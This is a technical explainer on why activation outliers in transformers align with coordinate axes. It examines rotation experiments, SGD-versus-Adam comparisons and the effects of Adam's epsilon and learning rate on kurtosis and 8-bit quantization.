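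The proof assumes fixed output weights, a simplified loss and clusters that are far enough apart, and they must be farther apart for smaller angles. In experiments with 10,000 sampled points, ordinary Adam behaved the same way outside these conditions. A rotation of π/32, less than 6 degrees, replaced its bent boundary with a straight one that was worse than gradient descent's. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 3 moved this boundary closer to gradient descent's, consistent with the two-parameter calculation. But it also made the boundary nearly straight when the data were not rotated, so Adam lost its advantage over gradient descent.

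DePavia and colleagues restored the bent boundary by rotating the parameters so that the axes were the eigenvectors of the average gradient outer product, then running Adam there with ε = 3. The average gradient outer product is a matrix of products of gradient entries, like the one in the example above. Its eigenvectors come from the gradients, so they rotate with the data. According to DePavia and colleagues' analysis, SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in a learned rotation, has the same property.

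The data doesn't fix the axes of a transformer's residual stream, because the model learns its own token embeddings, so the result applies to the stream in a more limited way. Each layer takes the stream as input, and how the features happen to lie relative to the axes can affect what the layer learns to do with them under Adam.

### What equivariance predicts for the residual stream

Suppose the optimizer is equivariant and every weight starts as an independent Gaussian number, with equal variance within each matrix. Rotating such a matrix gives another that is equally likely. Equivariance preserves this rotation throughout training, so for every rotation R, a trained model whose stream vector for some token is x is as likely as one whose vector is Rx. The direction of x is therefore uniformly random, which gives a precise prediction about outliers.

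At width 1280, the token kurtosis should therefore stay close to its baseline of 3. By the standard formula for Gaussian samples, it varies by only about 0.14 between random draws. This holds whatever features the model has learned, even if one direction dominates all the others, since that direction is no more likely to lie along an axis than anywhere else. No axis is favored on average, and a token kurtosis in the hundreds would be practically impossible in any run. The prediction depends on single-scale normalization, exact arithmetic and an equivariant update for every parameter. It also depends on the Gaussian start, because weights drawn uniformly from an interval fill a cube, which has preferred axes, unlike a sphere.

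For Adam, the same argument shows only that every coordinate has the same chance of becoming large, because only reorderings and sign flips of the coordinates carry through to the end of training. This is compatible with a token kurtosis near 3 or near 1280.

Adam's first step even points away from outliers, because it moves each entry of a weight matrix up or down by about η. The vector that a hidden unit writes to the stream therefore changes by about the same magnitude in all d coordinates. A vector with equal numbers of +1 and −1 entries has a kurtosis of 1, the lowest possible value. The weights in DePavia and colleagues' theorem likewise end up on the diagonal, with equal entries, rather than on an axis.

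Adam's dependence on the axes need not produce a systematic effect. In Singh's matrix problem, each random rotation of the starting point led Adam to a different solution, but the recovery error in the rotated runs differed from that in the standard basis by only −0.008 ± 0.017 on average. Because its updates depend on the axes, Adam can align large activations with the coordinates of the residual stream. Whether it does so, and why only a few coordinates would grow so large, depends on how the gradients of a real transformer behave over many thousands of steps.

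## How were layer normalization and floating-point precision ruled out?

In March 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of why the outliers line up with the coordinate axes. They considered three operations that treat these axes differently from other directions: layer normalization, floating-point arithmetic and Adam's separate scaling of each parameter. They tested the first two, found that neither explained the outliers, and attributed them to Adam, the only candidate left.

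The reference model had 200 million parameters and a width of 1280. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 at least once. This number grew from the early layers to the late ones, and other thresholds gave similar results. The comparison between models used token kurtosis, which was far above 3 in the reference model.

The blog post *Residual Streams* reproduces both measurements outside Anthropic's code, on the public language models GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Kurtosis was high in the original coordinates and about 3 after a fixed random rotation.

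### Replacing LayerNorm

LayerNorm was the obvious candidate cause because it is the one notable operation in a standard transformer's forward pass (the computation from input to prediction) that depends on the choice of axes. It applies a separate gain to each axis and subtracts the mean of the entries, which removes the vector's component along the direction (1, 1, ..., 1). A rotation would change that direction. He and colleagues note that earlier work had attributed the outliers to LayerNorm's learned gains and biases.

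Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a normalization that has neither property:

$$\text{norm}(x) = \alpha\,\frac{x}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

Here α is a single learned number for the whole vector. Rotating a vector does not change the root mean square of its entries, so norm(Rx) = R norm(x) for any rotation R. Apart from rounding, no step of the forward pass now depends on the axes.

The new model reached the same loss as the one with LayerNorm. Its kurtosis was broadly similar and, if anything, higher, so the outliers can arise without LayerNorm's gains or its subtraction of the mean. Kaul and colleagues later repeated the test on their own GPT-2 models, trained with a single-scale normalization, without biases, or with both changes. Kurtosis stayed high in these models too.

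Normalization may still contribute to the outliers, because both teams removed only the part that depends on the axes and kept the division by the vector's size. That division treats all directions alike, so it can't favor an axis by itself, but it can affect how large a coordinate grows once something else has favored that axis. He and colleagues found that outliers shrink greatly when normalization layers are absent altogether.

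### The floating-point hypothesis

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein had suggested a different cause, floating-point precision. Computers store a transformer's numbers with limited precision, typically 16 or 32 bits, and adding a small number to a large one loses some of the small number's digits. A model with features of very different magnitudes might therefore do better to keep the large ones in separate coordinates.

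The common 16-bit floating-point format keeps 11 significant binary digits, so the numbers it can represent are about 0.001 apart between 1 and 2, and about 0.03 apart between 32 and 64. Suppose one feature has a magnitude of 50, and a second, weaker feature adds 0.01 to every coordinate of a stream of width 1280.

- If the strong feature lies along a random direction, a typical coordinate holds about 1.4 from it. Rounding can then shift each sum by up to 0.0005, which is 5% of the weak feature's contribution, and this happens in nearly all coordinates.
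- If the strong feature has a coordinate to itself, that coordinate holds 50, and adding 0.01 to it changes nothing, because the result rounds back to 50. The other 1279 coordinates hold only small numbers and keep the weak feature almost exactly.

The second arrangement is better for the weak feature, so training might drift towards it. Rounding errors are about 8,000 times smaller in 32-bit arithmetic, so this explanation is much less plausible there.

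### Rotating a trained model

With the new normalization in place, Elhage and colleagues could test the hypothesis. They drew a random rotation and multiplied it (or its transpose) into every matrix of the trained model that reads from or writes to the residual stream. In exact arithmetic, the rotated model computes the same function. But its outliers no longer lie along single coordinates, so if the original arrangement helped precision, the loss should rise.

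The original model's loss was about 3.02 nats, a perplexity of about 20.5. Random rotations raised the loss slightly on average, by much less than it varied between models trained from different random starting weights. The result also confirmed that the team had not overlooked any other dependence on the axes in the forward pass.

Even if a trained model works equally well in any coordinates, that doesn't explain how the outliers arose. The rotations were slightly harmful on average, and a small advantage for the original coordinates could in principle steer training over many steps. Rounding could also matter in the backward pass, which computes the gradients. Gradient entries can span many orders of magnitude, and the rotation test did not involve them.

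### Training with rotations

To cover the training process, Elhage and colleagues put rotations into the model before training it. They drew the rotation matrices at the start, kept them fixed, and applied them to the activations at every read from the stream and every write to it. If z is the residual stream vector, a layer with reading matrix W_in and writing matrix W_out then computes

$$z \leftarrow z + B\,W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, A\, z)$$

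where A and B are the rotations for that layer's read and write. A rotation next to a freely trainable matrix does not change which functions the model can represent. It does separate the coordinates of the stream from the coordinates of the weights, which is where Adam does its scaling.

They trained two versions. In the *shared rotation* model, every read used the same rotation R and every write used its transpose. In the *independent rotations* model, every read and write had its own random rotation. They then measured kurtosis in the stream itself and in what they call the computation basis, the coordinates of the vector after the rotation, just before it enters the first matrix of a feed-forward block.

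| Model | Loss | Kurtosis in the stream | Kurtosis in the computation basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | baseline | far above 3 | the same coordinates as the stream |
| Shared rotation | same as baseline | almost exactly 3 | about as high as in the reference model |
| Independent rotations | same as baseline | almost exactly 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

The loss curves differed slightly early in training, but within about a billion tokens the differences were small enough that the team believed they were noise.

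**The shared rotation.** Let x = Rz be the stream vector as the layers receive it. Multiplying the update above by R gives

$$x \leftarrow x + R R^\top W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x) = x + W_{out}\, f(W_{in}\, x)$$

This is the equation of a model without rotations. With single-scale normalization and exact arithmetic, the weights therefore have the same gradients and Adam updates as in an ordinary model with the same starting weights and data. The stream z is a rotated copy of x, so its kurtosis should be near 3 for the same reason that rotating a finished model's activations gives 3.

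The only real difference from the reference model is where some of the rounding happens. The layers sum their outputs in the coordinates of z, and the backward pass sums the gradients there too. If rounding in these sums caused the alignment, the heavy tails should have appeared in z. They appeared in x instead, at about their usual strength. Elhage and colleagues consider this strong evidence against the floating-point hypothesis, which is a fair judgment for sums in the stream.

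The equivalence also means that the experiment can't distinguish Adam from any other cause that acts on the weights' coordinates. Rounding *inside* a layer, where a matrix product sums 1280 terms of different sizes, still happens in the computation basis, so it remains a possible cause.

No single change of coordinates undoes the independent rotations. If an earlier layer writes with rotation B and a later one reads with rotation A, the later layer receives the earlier one's output multiplied by AB, which is also a random rotation. A value that is large in one coordinate of the earlier layer's output is therefore spread over all the coordinates of the later layer's input.

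The match with the baseline loss is more informative here than in the shared-rotation model, where the mathematics makes it almost inevitable. Elhage and colleagues conclude that transformers don't need a privileged basis to train or work properly, and that the alignment looks like a side effect of training. They also reason that if the standard axes mattered for precision, forcing the layers to work in many unrelated bases should have hurt the model substantially. They count the lack of harm as only moderate evidence against the floating-point hypothesis. It fits the later finding by Maes and colleagues that Adam trained GPT-2 no more slowly when each rotation mixed only weights leading into the same output neuron.

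### Do the layers build the outliers together?

If each layer could produce outliers alone, each layer of the independent-rotations model should have heavy tails in its own computation basis, but the tails there were very small. Elhage and colleagues infer that the layers must share a basis for the outliers to reach their full size. They describe the layers as "colluding", with each layer having a small effect and most of the alignment coming from all of them together.

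Addition accounts for at least part of this. Suppose 20 layers each write a value of 2 into the same coordinate of their own output, and all other entries of the stream are standard normal. If the layers share a basis, the values add up to 40 in one coordinate, and the token kurtosis at width 1280 is about 400. If every layer writes in its own random basis, each value of 2 contributes only about 0.06 to any given coordinate of the stream, with a random sign. The 20 contributions add up to about 0.25, too small to notice among entries of typical size 1. Layers might also reinforce one another during training, because a coordinate that is already large changes the gradients of every matrix that reads it. The experiment does not separate these two effects.

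The weights of trained models are consistent with the outliers being added to the residual stream. In the models that Kaul and colleagues trained, the largest weights were those acting on the outlier coordinates, such as the weights that attention and feed-forward blocks use to write to them. The team argues that Adam must have given these few weights unusually large updates.

Tim Dettmers, who led the work on 8-bit quantization that prompted the Anthropic study, had already described layers converging on common coordinates. Dettmers (2022), in *LLM.int8() and Emergent Features*, reports that the agreement increases with model size:

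- With 125 million parameters, outliers begin in the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values of attention.
- Between 350 million and 1.3 billion, they also occur in the feed-forward blocks and the attention outputs. Some successive layers use the same coordinate, but the choice can vary between layers and between batches of text.
- Between 2.7 and 6 billion, about 60% of layers agree on the coordinate.
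- At about 6.7 billion, all of them do. The outliers then grow quickly, from about 15 in a model with 6 billion parameters to about 60 in one with 13 billion.

He warns that the observations that appear in the post but not in the paper are less robust. The jump in size after the layers agree would be expected if the layers add to a common total, but larger models also differ in many other ways.

Dettmers also proposes a function for the shared coordinate. Suppose its value is about −60 on every token. A feed-forward block can switch off a hidden unit by giving it a positive weight on that coordinate, because the large negative contribution outweighs the other inputs and the nonlinearity maps the result to roughly zero. A negative weight keeps the unit on. Every layer can do this because the coordinate always has the same sign and a large value.

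This would explain why layers benefit from using the same direction, but not why that direction should be a coordinate axis, because a reading matrix can pick out any direction equally well by using that direction as its row of weights. The independent-rotations model performed as well as the baseline with almost no alignment. Either it had a similar large signal along some direction between the axes, or a model of 200 million parameters can perform well without one. Kurtosis can't distinguish these cases, since it only registers what lies along the axes. "Colluding" is therefore well supported as an account of how the outliers come to be aligned, but not of how large signals arise.

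*Residual Streams* found that language models already show alignment in the embeddings, before any layer has written to the stream. This complicates the idea that the outliers are mainly a sum of many layers' outputs, because such a sum can't produce alignment in the embeddings. But the layers all read the embeddings, and their gradients shape the embedding matrix during training, so a shared basis could matter there as well.

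### How far elimination supports Adam

Elhage and colleagues "confidently" rule out LayerNorm and floating-point precision, though they add that the case on precision is not completely airtight. They "provisionally" conclude that Adam is to blame because its scaling is the strongest remaining operation they know of that depends on the axes, but they say an additional, unidentified mechanism may be at work.

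The argument by elimination is limited because the study considered only a few possible causes. Dropout, for example, sets randomly chosen entries to zero during training, so applying it to layer outputs treats the coordinate axes differently from other directions. Drawing the starting weights from a uniform distribution would do the same. Neither seems likely to create values 20 times larger than the rest, but the study did not test them.

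In the rotation experiments, the heavy tails followed the coordinates of the weights and nearly vanished when the weight matrices had no coordinates in common. This is expected if Adam is the cause, because its scaling acts on individual weights. However, rounding inside the layers would also follow the weights, and none of the experiments changed the optimizer. The study therefore narrows the cause to something that acts in the coordinates of the weights, with Adam as the best candidate.

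Elimination also works poorly when two causes act together. Adam might determine where the large values lie while normalization affects how large they become, in which case removing either could reduce the outliers. Testing one factor at a time can then lead researchers to rule out a real contributor or to think one cause is sufficient by itself.

According to Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer*, the team left several follow-up experiments to others, including training the same kind of model with SGD. Such a run can use the same normalization and floating-point format, so outliers caused by either of these alone should still appear with SGD, while outliers that require Adam's scaling should not.

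## Do transformers trained with SGD lack the outliers?

In 2024, Caples and Neuhaus ran the missing experiment on a transformer with 12 million parameters, small enough to make training with SGD practical despite its slow progress. They used TinyStories, a collection of computer-generated children's stories from which models of about this size can learn to write coherent stories. The run with Adam took less than 15 minutes on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip.

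With Adam, a few coordinates became more and more prominent, and excess kurtosis (0 for Gaussian entries) passed 100 by the end of training. Caples and Neuhaus then trained the same model using SGD with momentum until it reached the same loss, which took about 16 times as many steps. With SGD, excess kurtosis stayed near 0 throughout. They call the result conclusive, and it is hard to dispute for this model, but they tested only one small transformer on one easy dataset.

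### GPT-2 models trained on web text

Kaul and colleagues made a similar comparison on a model about ten times larger. They trained GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters and a width of 768 on the English part of C4, a large collection of web text. Each batch contained 512 sequences of up to 256 tokens. The Adam and RMSProp runs lasted 40,000 steps, or about 5 billion tokens, and the SGD runs were 8 times longer. The peak learning rate was 0.001 for Adam and 0.2 for SGD. The table gives the average token kurtosis, which is 3 for Gaussian entries.

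| Optimizer | Steps | Perplexity | Token kurtosis | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 40,000 | 26.6 | 140.0 | 432.0 |
| RMSProp | 40,000 | 27.4 | 70.5 | 302.2 |
| SGD with momentum | 320,000 | 25.3 | 5.0 | 17.8 |
| SGD without momentum | 320,000 | 33.4 | 3.2 | 13.1 |

Both SGD models have kurtosis close to the Gaussian baseline, while the models trained with Adam and RMSProp, which scale each parameter separately, are far from it. RMSProp produced about half of Adam's kurtosis. Kaul and colleagues write that SGD gave the highest perplexity and Adam the lowest, but in their table this is true only for SGD without momentum. With momentum, the longer SGD run ended with a lower perplexity than Adam.

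Unlike a standard GPT-2, all four models have no biases, a single learned scale in their normalization, and a modified softmax. The standard softmax turns a head's attention scores into weights that add up to 1. Kaul and colleagues' version, *softmax-1*, adds 1 to the denominator, so the weights can add up to less than 1 and a head can attend to almost nothing. Even with Adam, these changes halved the kurtosis from the standard design's 291.7.

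The table therefore doesn't show what SGD does in a standard GPT-2. This matters because Kaul and colleagues' rotated version of Adam also gave a kurtosis near 3 in the modified design, but no longer did when they restored either the standard softmax or per-coordinate gains. Per-coordinate gains also break the equivariance of SGD, since each gain belongs to one axis.

SGD with momentum gives a kurtosis of 5.0, which is far below 140 but higher than the theory predicts. At width 768, the kurtosis of a random direction has a standard deviation of only about 0.18, so 3.2 is an ordinary value and 5.0 is about eleven standard deviations too high. Momentum alone can't explain this, because SGD with momentum is equivariant too. Something else in the run must have favored the axes slightly. Rounding could have done so, as could dropout if the run used it, but the comparison doesn't include a test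 of either.

### An image classifier without attention

SGD trains language models so slowly that it is hard to compare the two optimizers on them. He et al. therefore chose a task on which both make similar progress. They trained a network of feed-forward blocks with residual connections to classify the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten categories. The network had 6 layers, a width of 1024 and 15 million parameters. Both optimizers ran for 200 passes through the data in batches of 2048, with a peak learning rate of 3 for SGD and 0.003 for Adam.

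Training accuracy rose at about the same speed with Adam and SGD. The RMS kurtosis used by He and colleagues, which has a minimum of 1, was always higher with Adam than with SGD, with or without normalization layers. Normalization raised kurtosis with either optimizer. In the SGD model with the usual pre-norm layout, kurtosis fell during training.

The experiment supports the same conclusion with equal training lengths, but the effect it measures is much weaker. With Adam, kurtosis peaked at around 40 in individual layers, compared with over 1000 in a pre-norm language model with 1.2 billion parameters in the same study. Width does not explain the difference from smaller language models, since the image network was wider than the team's standard transformer. Outliers also appeared only after He and colleagues whitened the inputs, a linear transformation that makes the input coordinates uncorrelated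 with equal variance, so the structure of the data mattered as well as the use of Adam.

### Did the SGD models train far enough?

A transformer with random weights has a kurtosis of about 3, and the kurtosis will stay there if SGD hardly trains the model. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) trained the same model with different optimizers for up to 4000 steps. With plain SGD, its validation loss stayed above 8, a perplexity of about 3000. Adding momentum brought the loss down to about 5.1, a perplexity of about 160. Low kurtosis in models with losses this high would be weak evidence that SGD doesn't produce outliers.

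The two language-model tests are much stronger. Caples and Neuhaus matched the loss directly. Kaul and colleagues provide a useful comparison in their main experiments, where they trained the same design with Adam for 320,000 steps, as long as the SGD runs. The Adam model reached a perplexity of 22.7, clearly better than the 25.3 of SGD with momentum. Its kurtosis was 144 on all tokens after the first and 175 on the first.

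The SGD model with momentum has a perplexity between those of two Adam models (22.7 and 26.6), both of which have a kurtosis of 140 or more, so poor training can't explain its kurtosis of 5.0. Poor training may still explain part of the result for SGD without momentum, where the perplexity is much worse, at 33.4.

Learning rate is harder to control for. SGD's step size depends on the size of the gradient and Adam's hardly does, so a learning rate of 0.2 for SGD isn't comparable to 0.001 for Adam.

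Learning rate does affect outliers when the optimizer stays the same. He and colleagues reduced them by lowering Adam's peak rate from 0.001 to 0.0003, with no loss in training speed. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports the size of massive activations for five learning rates:

| Peak learning rate | Perplexity | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.000075 | 11.8 | 1447 |
| 0.00015 | 10.7 | 2251 |
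| 0.0003 | 10.1 | 3818 |
| 0.0006 | 10.0 | 3773 |
| 0.0012 | 10.2 | 2723 |

The largest value is 2.6 times the smallest, and the relationship is not monotonic. In Kaul and colleagues' models, Adam's largest activation is 24 times that of SGD with momentum, and its kurtosis is 28 times as high. A poorly matched learning rate could explain some of this, but probably not most of it. The equivariance argument makes the stronger prediction that SGD's kurtosis stays near 3 at *every* learning rate. Measuring kurtosis across a sweep of SGD's learning rate would test this with little compute.

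Training with small batches could make the comparison fairer, because one could then match the training data, the number of steps and the final loss all at once. *Is your batch size the problem?* (2025) shows that SGD can train language models as well as Adam on the same number of tokens, given small enough batches and suitable gradient clipping and momentum. SGD does poorly at large batch sizes, and Kaul and colleagues used batches of about 130,000 tokens, which is probably part of why SGD needed 8 times as many steps.

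Even a perfectly matched comparison of Adam and SGD would not show which of two changes explains a difference in outliers. Switching to SGD removes both the separate scale for each parameter and the adjustment of the overall step size to the size of the gradients. Adam with one shared scale, which Singh used in the matrix problem, removes only the separate scales. If it also produced a kurtosis near 3 in a language model, that would be much stronger evidence that the outliers come from the separate scales.

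### Larger models

The largest language model in these SGD tests has 130 million parameters, so the tests do not reach the sizes at which outliers cause the most trouble. Dettmers found that all layers share the same outlier coordinate only at about 6.7 billion parameters.

Kaul and colleagues' Adam models give some idea of whether small models show the same phenomenon. Their kurtosis grows with model size, but so does the maximum possible kurtosis, which is roughly the width. The last column shows the kurtosis as a fraction of that maximum.

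| Parameters | Width | Kurtosis after the first token | Share of the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million | 512 | 77.9 | 15% |
| 130 million | 768 | 141.5 | 18% |
| 350 million | 1024 | 161.8 | 16% |
| 1.4 billion | 2048 | 351.9 | 17% |

Kurtosis as a share of its maximum hardly changes over a 23-fold increase in parameters, except on the first token, where it rises from 61% to 81%. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different amounts of text, but it suggests that the effect in the 130-million-parameter test is the same one that occurs in larger models, rather than a weak precursor.

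Later work has cited the small SGD tests more often than it has repeated them. *S2D* lists the difference in kurtosis between Adam and SGD among its evidence that outliers are artifacts of optimization. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, names adaptive optimizers such as Adam as a primary source of outliers. The large model it describes, with 1.4 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens, used Muon together with other changes, not SGD. Such results are relevant to whether outliers require Adam, but they do not show whether a model of that size trained with SGD would have them.

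The obvious obstacle to testing this on a large model is compute, since SGD needs 8 to 16 times as many steps. The theory gives no reason to expect a different result at that scale, because the equivariance of SGD doesn't depend on the number of parameters. But its practical assumptions are less likely to hold for large models, which developers train with per-coordinate gains and low-precision arithmetic.

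### Large directions between the axes

Kurtosis measures only what lies along the axes, so a model trained with SGD could still have values as large as Adam's outliers along some other direction. If so, Adam would affect only where the large values appear, not whether they exist.

The activations that Kaul and colleagues report limit how large a feature along a random direction could be in their SGD models. Suppose an SGD model had such a feature with magnitude 432, the largest Adam activation. At width 768, it would contribute about 432/√768 ≈ 15.6 to a typical coordinate and around 53 to the largest. The largest SGD activations were 17.8 with momentum and 13.1 without, which by the same calculation correspond to vectors of length at most about 145 and 107. So the SGD models seem to lack anything as large as the Adam outliers in absolute terms.

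They could still have a direction that dominates relative to the rest of the stream, and relative size is what matters to layers that normalize their input. He and colleagues derive an identity that separates the two cases. Rescale the stream vectors of n tokens so that their average squared entry is 1, and let C_ij be the average over tokens of the product of coordinates i and j. Then

$$\text{RMS kurtosis} + \frac{1}{d}\sum_{i\neq j} C_{ij}^2 = \frac{1}{n^2 d}\sum_{\alpha,\beta} (x_\alpha \cdot x_\beta)^2$$

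The right side contains only inner products between tokens, which no rotation of the stream can change. It is large when many tokens point in similar directions. On the left side, that shared direction raises the kurtosis if it lies along an axis, and the products of different coordinates if it lies between axes. In the earlier example with a value of 50 on every token at width 1280, the right side is about 560 both before and after a random rotation. Kurtosis accounts for nearly all of that before the rotation, but only 1.9 afterwards.

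This second case occurs in practice. He and colleagues found lower kurtosis but higher similarity between tokens with two optimizers that run Adam or AdaFactor in learned rotations than with the ordinary versions. The products of different coordinates accounted for nearly all of that similarity. These models had strong shared directions that did not show up in the kurtosis.

Evidence from small models suggests that transformers trained with SGD have weaker outliers. He and colleagues report that kurtosis and the similarity between inputs go together in an image classifier, whether it is trained with Adam or SGD, so the SGD models presumably had weaker shared directions as well as lower kurtosis.

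Guo, Pai and colleagues (2024), in *Active-Dormant Attention Heads*, measured the length of the stream vector, which does not depend on the choice of axes. They trained small transformers on an artificial language with 64 symbols. Each symbol normally depends on the one before it, but after any of three "trigger" symbols the model must copy the symbol that came before the trigger. In a three-layer model trained with Adam, the first token's vector grew far longer than the others. With SGD it did not, although attention still concentrated on the first token. SGD therefore did not just spread the same massive activation across several axes, since the vector would then have been just as long.

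Guo and colleagues' result concerns massive activations on the first token, so it doesn't show whether any direction is large on every token. Checking for such a direction in an SGD-trained language model would only require computing the right side of He and colleagues' identity, or the average squared size along each direction, on the finished model.

### Switching from Adam to SGD

A reader asked Caples and Neuhaus what would happen if an Adam-trained model continued training with SGD. They guessed that the alignment would persist. They argued that SGD has no mechanism that opposes features on the axes, and that a model trained with SGD from the start lacks the alignment only because random weights are so unlikely to begin with it. They did not test this.

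The equivariance argument supports part of the guess, because SGD updates an aligned model and its randomly rotated copy equivalently. But SGD can change the size of the large values if that lowers the loss, and weight decay can shrink them.

McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, provide measurements that bear on their size. They studied their own models, trained with AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step), and Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints from throughout training. For each coordinate, let w be the weights that write to it and g their gradient. The maintaining force is

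$$G = \frac{-\langle w, g\rangle}{\lVert w\rVert^2}$$

G is the relative rate at which the gradient makes the weights w grow, per unit of learning rate. Weight decay with coefficient λ shrinks w at the relative rate λ, so the weights grow only if G is larger than λ, which is 0.01 for Pythia. When McClendon and colleagues used the plain gradient, G was only about 0.0001 for the large coordinates. When they divided the gradient by the square root of Adam's second moment, G exceeded 0.01 for the large coordinates and stayed near zero for random ones. Adam's scaling therefore keeps the large coordinates from decaying.

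If training continued with SGD and the same weight decay, these weights would initially shrink by a fraction of about 0.0099 times the learning rate per step. At the peak learning rate of 0.2 that Kaul and colleagues used for SGD, they would halve in about 350 steps. This estimate is rough, because a model that relies on the large values would develop stronger gradients as they shrank.

Shrinking the large values would not necessarily remove their alignment with the axes. Weight decay multiplies all weights by the same factor, and kurtosis does not depend on overall scale, so the values could become much smaller while kurtosis remained high. Caples and Neuhaus would then still be right about the axes.

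*Do We Need Adam?* (2026) comes closest to a real example of the switch. It used SGD for reinforcement learning on existing language models, and SGD matched or outperformed AdamW while changing fewer than 0.02% of the parameters. Outliers would almost certainly remain after such training, because the weights that produce them would hardly change. A proper test would require training with SGD long enough to change the model substantially.

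The timing of the switch would also matter. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, the three coordinates that ended up largest on the token with the most attention were already the top three by about step 4000 of 143,000. Their share of that token's squared length was 0.55 at step 16,000 and 0.99 at the end. Switching to SGD at step 16,000 would show whether their share keeps growing without Adam.

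## Which parts of Adam produce the outliers?

Replacing Adam with SGD changes several things at once, so it can't show which part of Adam produces the outliers. Elhage and colleagues attributed the outliers to Adam's separate scaling of each parameter. Changing one Adam setting at a time tests this more directly.

Only the division by √v̂ + ε depends on the axes. The global learning rate η and the momentum setting β₁ can still affect how large the outliers become once the division has favored some coordinates.

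### How epsilon limits the range of step sizes

Adam multiplies each parameter's averaged gradient by η/(√v̂ + ε). The step multiplier is this factor without η, or 1/(√v̂ + ε). If two parameters have gradients of typical size 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷, their values of √v̂ are also about 10⁻³ and 10⁻⁷. The last column gives the second parameter's step, as a fraction of η, if its gradient always has the same sign.

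| ε | Multiplier, gradient 10⁻³ | Multiplier, gradient 10⁻⁷ | Ratio | Step of the second parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ (default) | 1,000 | 9,090,909 | 9,091 | 0.91 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 999 | 909,091 | 910 | 0.091 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 990 | 99,010 | 100 | 0.0099 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 769 | 3,332 | 4.3 | 0.0003 |

With the default ε, the second parameter moves almost as fast as the first, although its gradient is 10,000 times smaller. Under SGD both parameters would have the same multiplier, so their steps would differ by a factor of 10,000. Raising ε from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁵ brings Adam most of the way towards SGD for the second parameter and hardly changes the first parameter's step.

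A larger ε therefore makes the multipliers more equal. It also slows the training of parameters with small gradients, much like lowering the learning rate for those parameters only. If outliers shrink when ε rises, either effect could be responsible.

### The learning rate

In the 130-million-parameter models that He and colleagues trained on program code, lowering the peak learning rate from 0.001 to 0.0003 reduced RMS kurtosis across different types and placements of normalization layers. In a 1.2-billion-parameter model trained on books, lowering the peak from 0.001 to 0.0006 also reduced kurtosis and did not slow training. A schedule that kept the rate at its maximum for about three quarters of the run increased kurtosis.

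In the simplest case, the learning rate η doesn't change the balance between growth and weight decay, so it can't affect the size of the outliers in this way. AdamW changes a weight w by −η(u + λw), where u is the scaled gradient and λ is the weight decay coefficient. Both terms are multiplied by η, so the weight size at which they cancel doesn't depend on it.

The learning rate does determine how quickly the weights approach that size. Decay acts over roughly 1/(ηλ) steps. He and colleagues used λ = 0.1, which gives 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 33,000 at 0.0003. Their runs on program code lasted 80,000 steps, with the rate falling for most of that time, so the runs with the lower rate may have had less time for large weights to build up. Larger steps may also make the activations fluctuate more, which could itself raise kurtosis.

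### Epsilon in trained models

He and colleagues varied ε in the 130-million-parameter models and averaged each curve over three seeds. Between 10⁻⁶ and 3 × 10⁻⁴, every increase in ε lowered the kurtosis. Below 10⁻⁶, ε made less difference, presumably because √v̂ was already larger than 10⁻⁶ for most of the parameters that matter. Values below 3 × 10⁻⁴ did not noticeably change training speed. A larger ε generally reduced kurtosis in their image classifier too.

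The largest effect appeared in models with 7 billion parameters, trained on 6 billion tokens of web text. With the default ε, kurtosis averaged across layers rose above 600. With ε = 10⁻⁵, it peaked below 10, but the loss fell significantly more slowly. Part of the difference in kurtosis may come from this slower progress, since He and colleagues didn't compare the models at equal loss.

The same change of ε had much less effect in OPT-125m. He and colleagues trained the model with the standard transformer block, which applies LayerNorm before each sub-block, and with two blocks designed to reduce outliers. One of these used gated attention, and the other was their own block without the usual normalization layers. They then converted the weights and activations to 8-bit integers and measured perplexity again.

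| Block | Peak learning rate | ε | RMS kurtosis | Perplexity | Perplexity in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0004 | 10⁻⁸ | 46.7 | 15.53 | 105.9 ± 25.0 |
| Standard | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 61.4 | 15.40 | 59.0 ± 10.7 |
| Standard | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 43.6 | 15.19 | 216.2 ± 87.5 |
| Gated attention | 0.0004 | 10⁻⁸ | 28.8 | 15.08 | 18.7 ± 0.09 |
| Gated attention | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 28.8 | 14.99 | 17.04 ± 0.09 |
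| Gated attention | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 16.0 | 14.78 | 15.54 ± 0.01 |
| No usual normalization | 0.0004 | 10⁻⁸ | 7.1 | 15.15 | 15.78 ± 0.03 |
| No usual normalization | 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ | 12.0 | 14.96 | 15.60 ± 0.01 |
| No usual normalization | 0.001 | 10⁻⁵ | 6.0 | 14.89 | 15.62 ± 0.02 |

In the standard block, the larger ε lowered kurtosis by only 29%, from 61.4 to 43.6, and 8-bit perplexity got much worse. In the other two blocks, it lowered kurtosis by 44% and 50%. Only the gated block's 8-bit perplexity improved, while the third block's had almost no room to improve. Full-precision perplexity improved slightly in all three, so the larger ε did not slow training at this size.

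The standard block also shows that average kurtosis can be a poor guide to the practical damage. Raising the learning rate increased kurtosis but lowered the 8-bit perplexity, and raising ε did the opposite. The error ranges in the table come from repeating the conversion with different random data, not from retraining the model, so they don't measure how much kurtosis would vary between training runs with the same settings.

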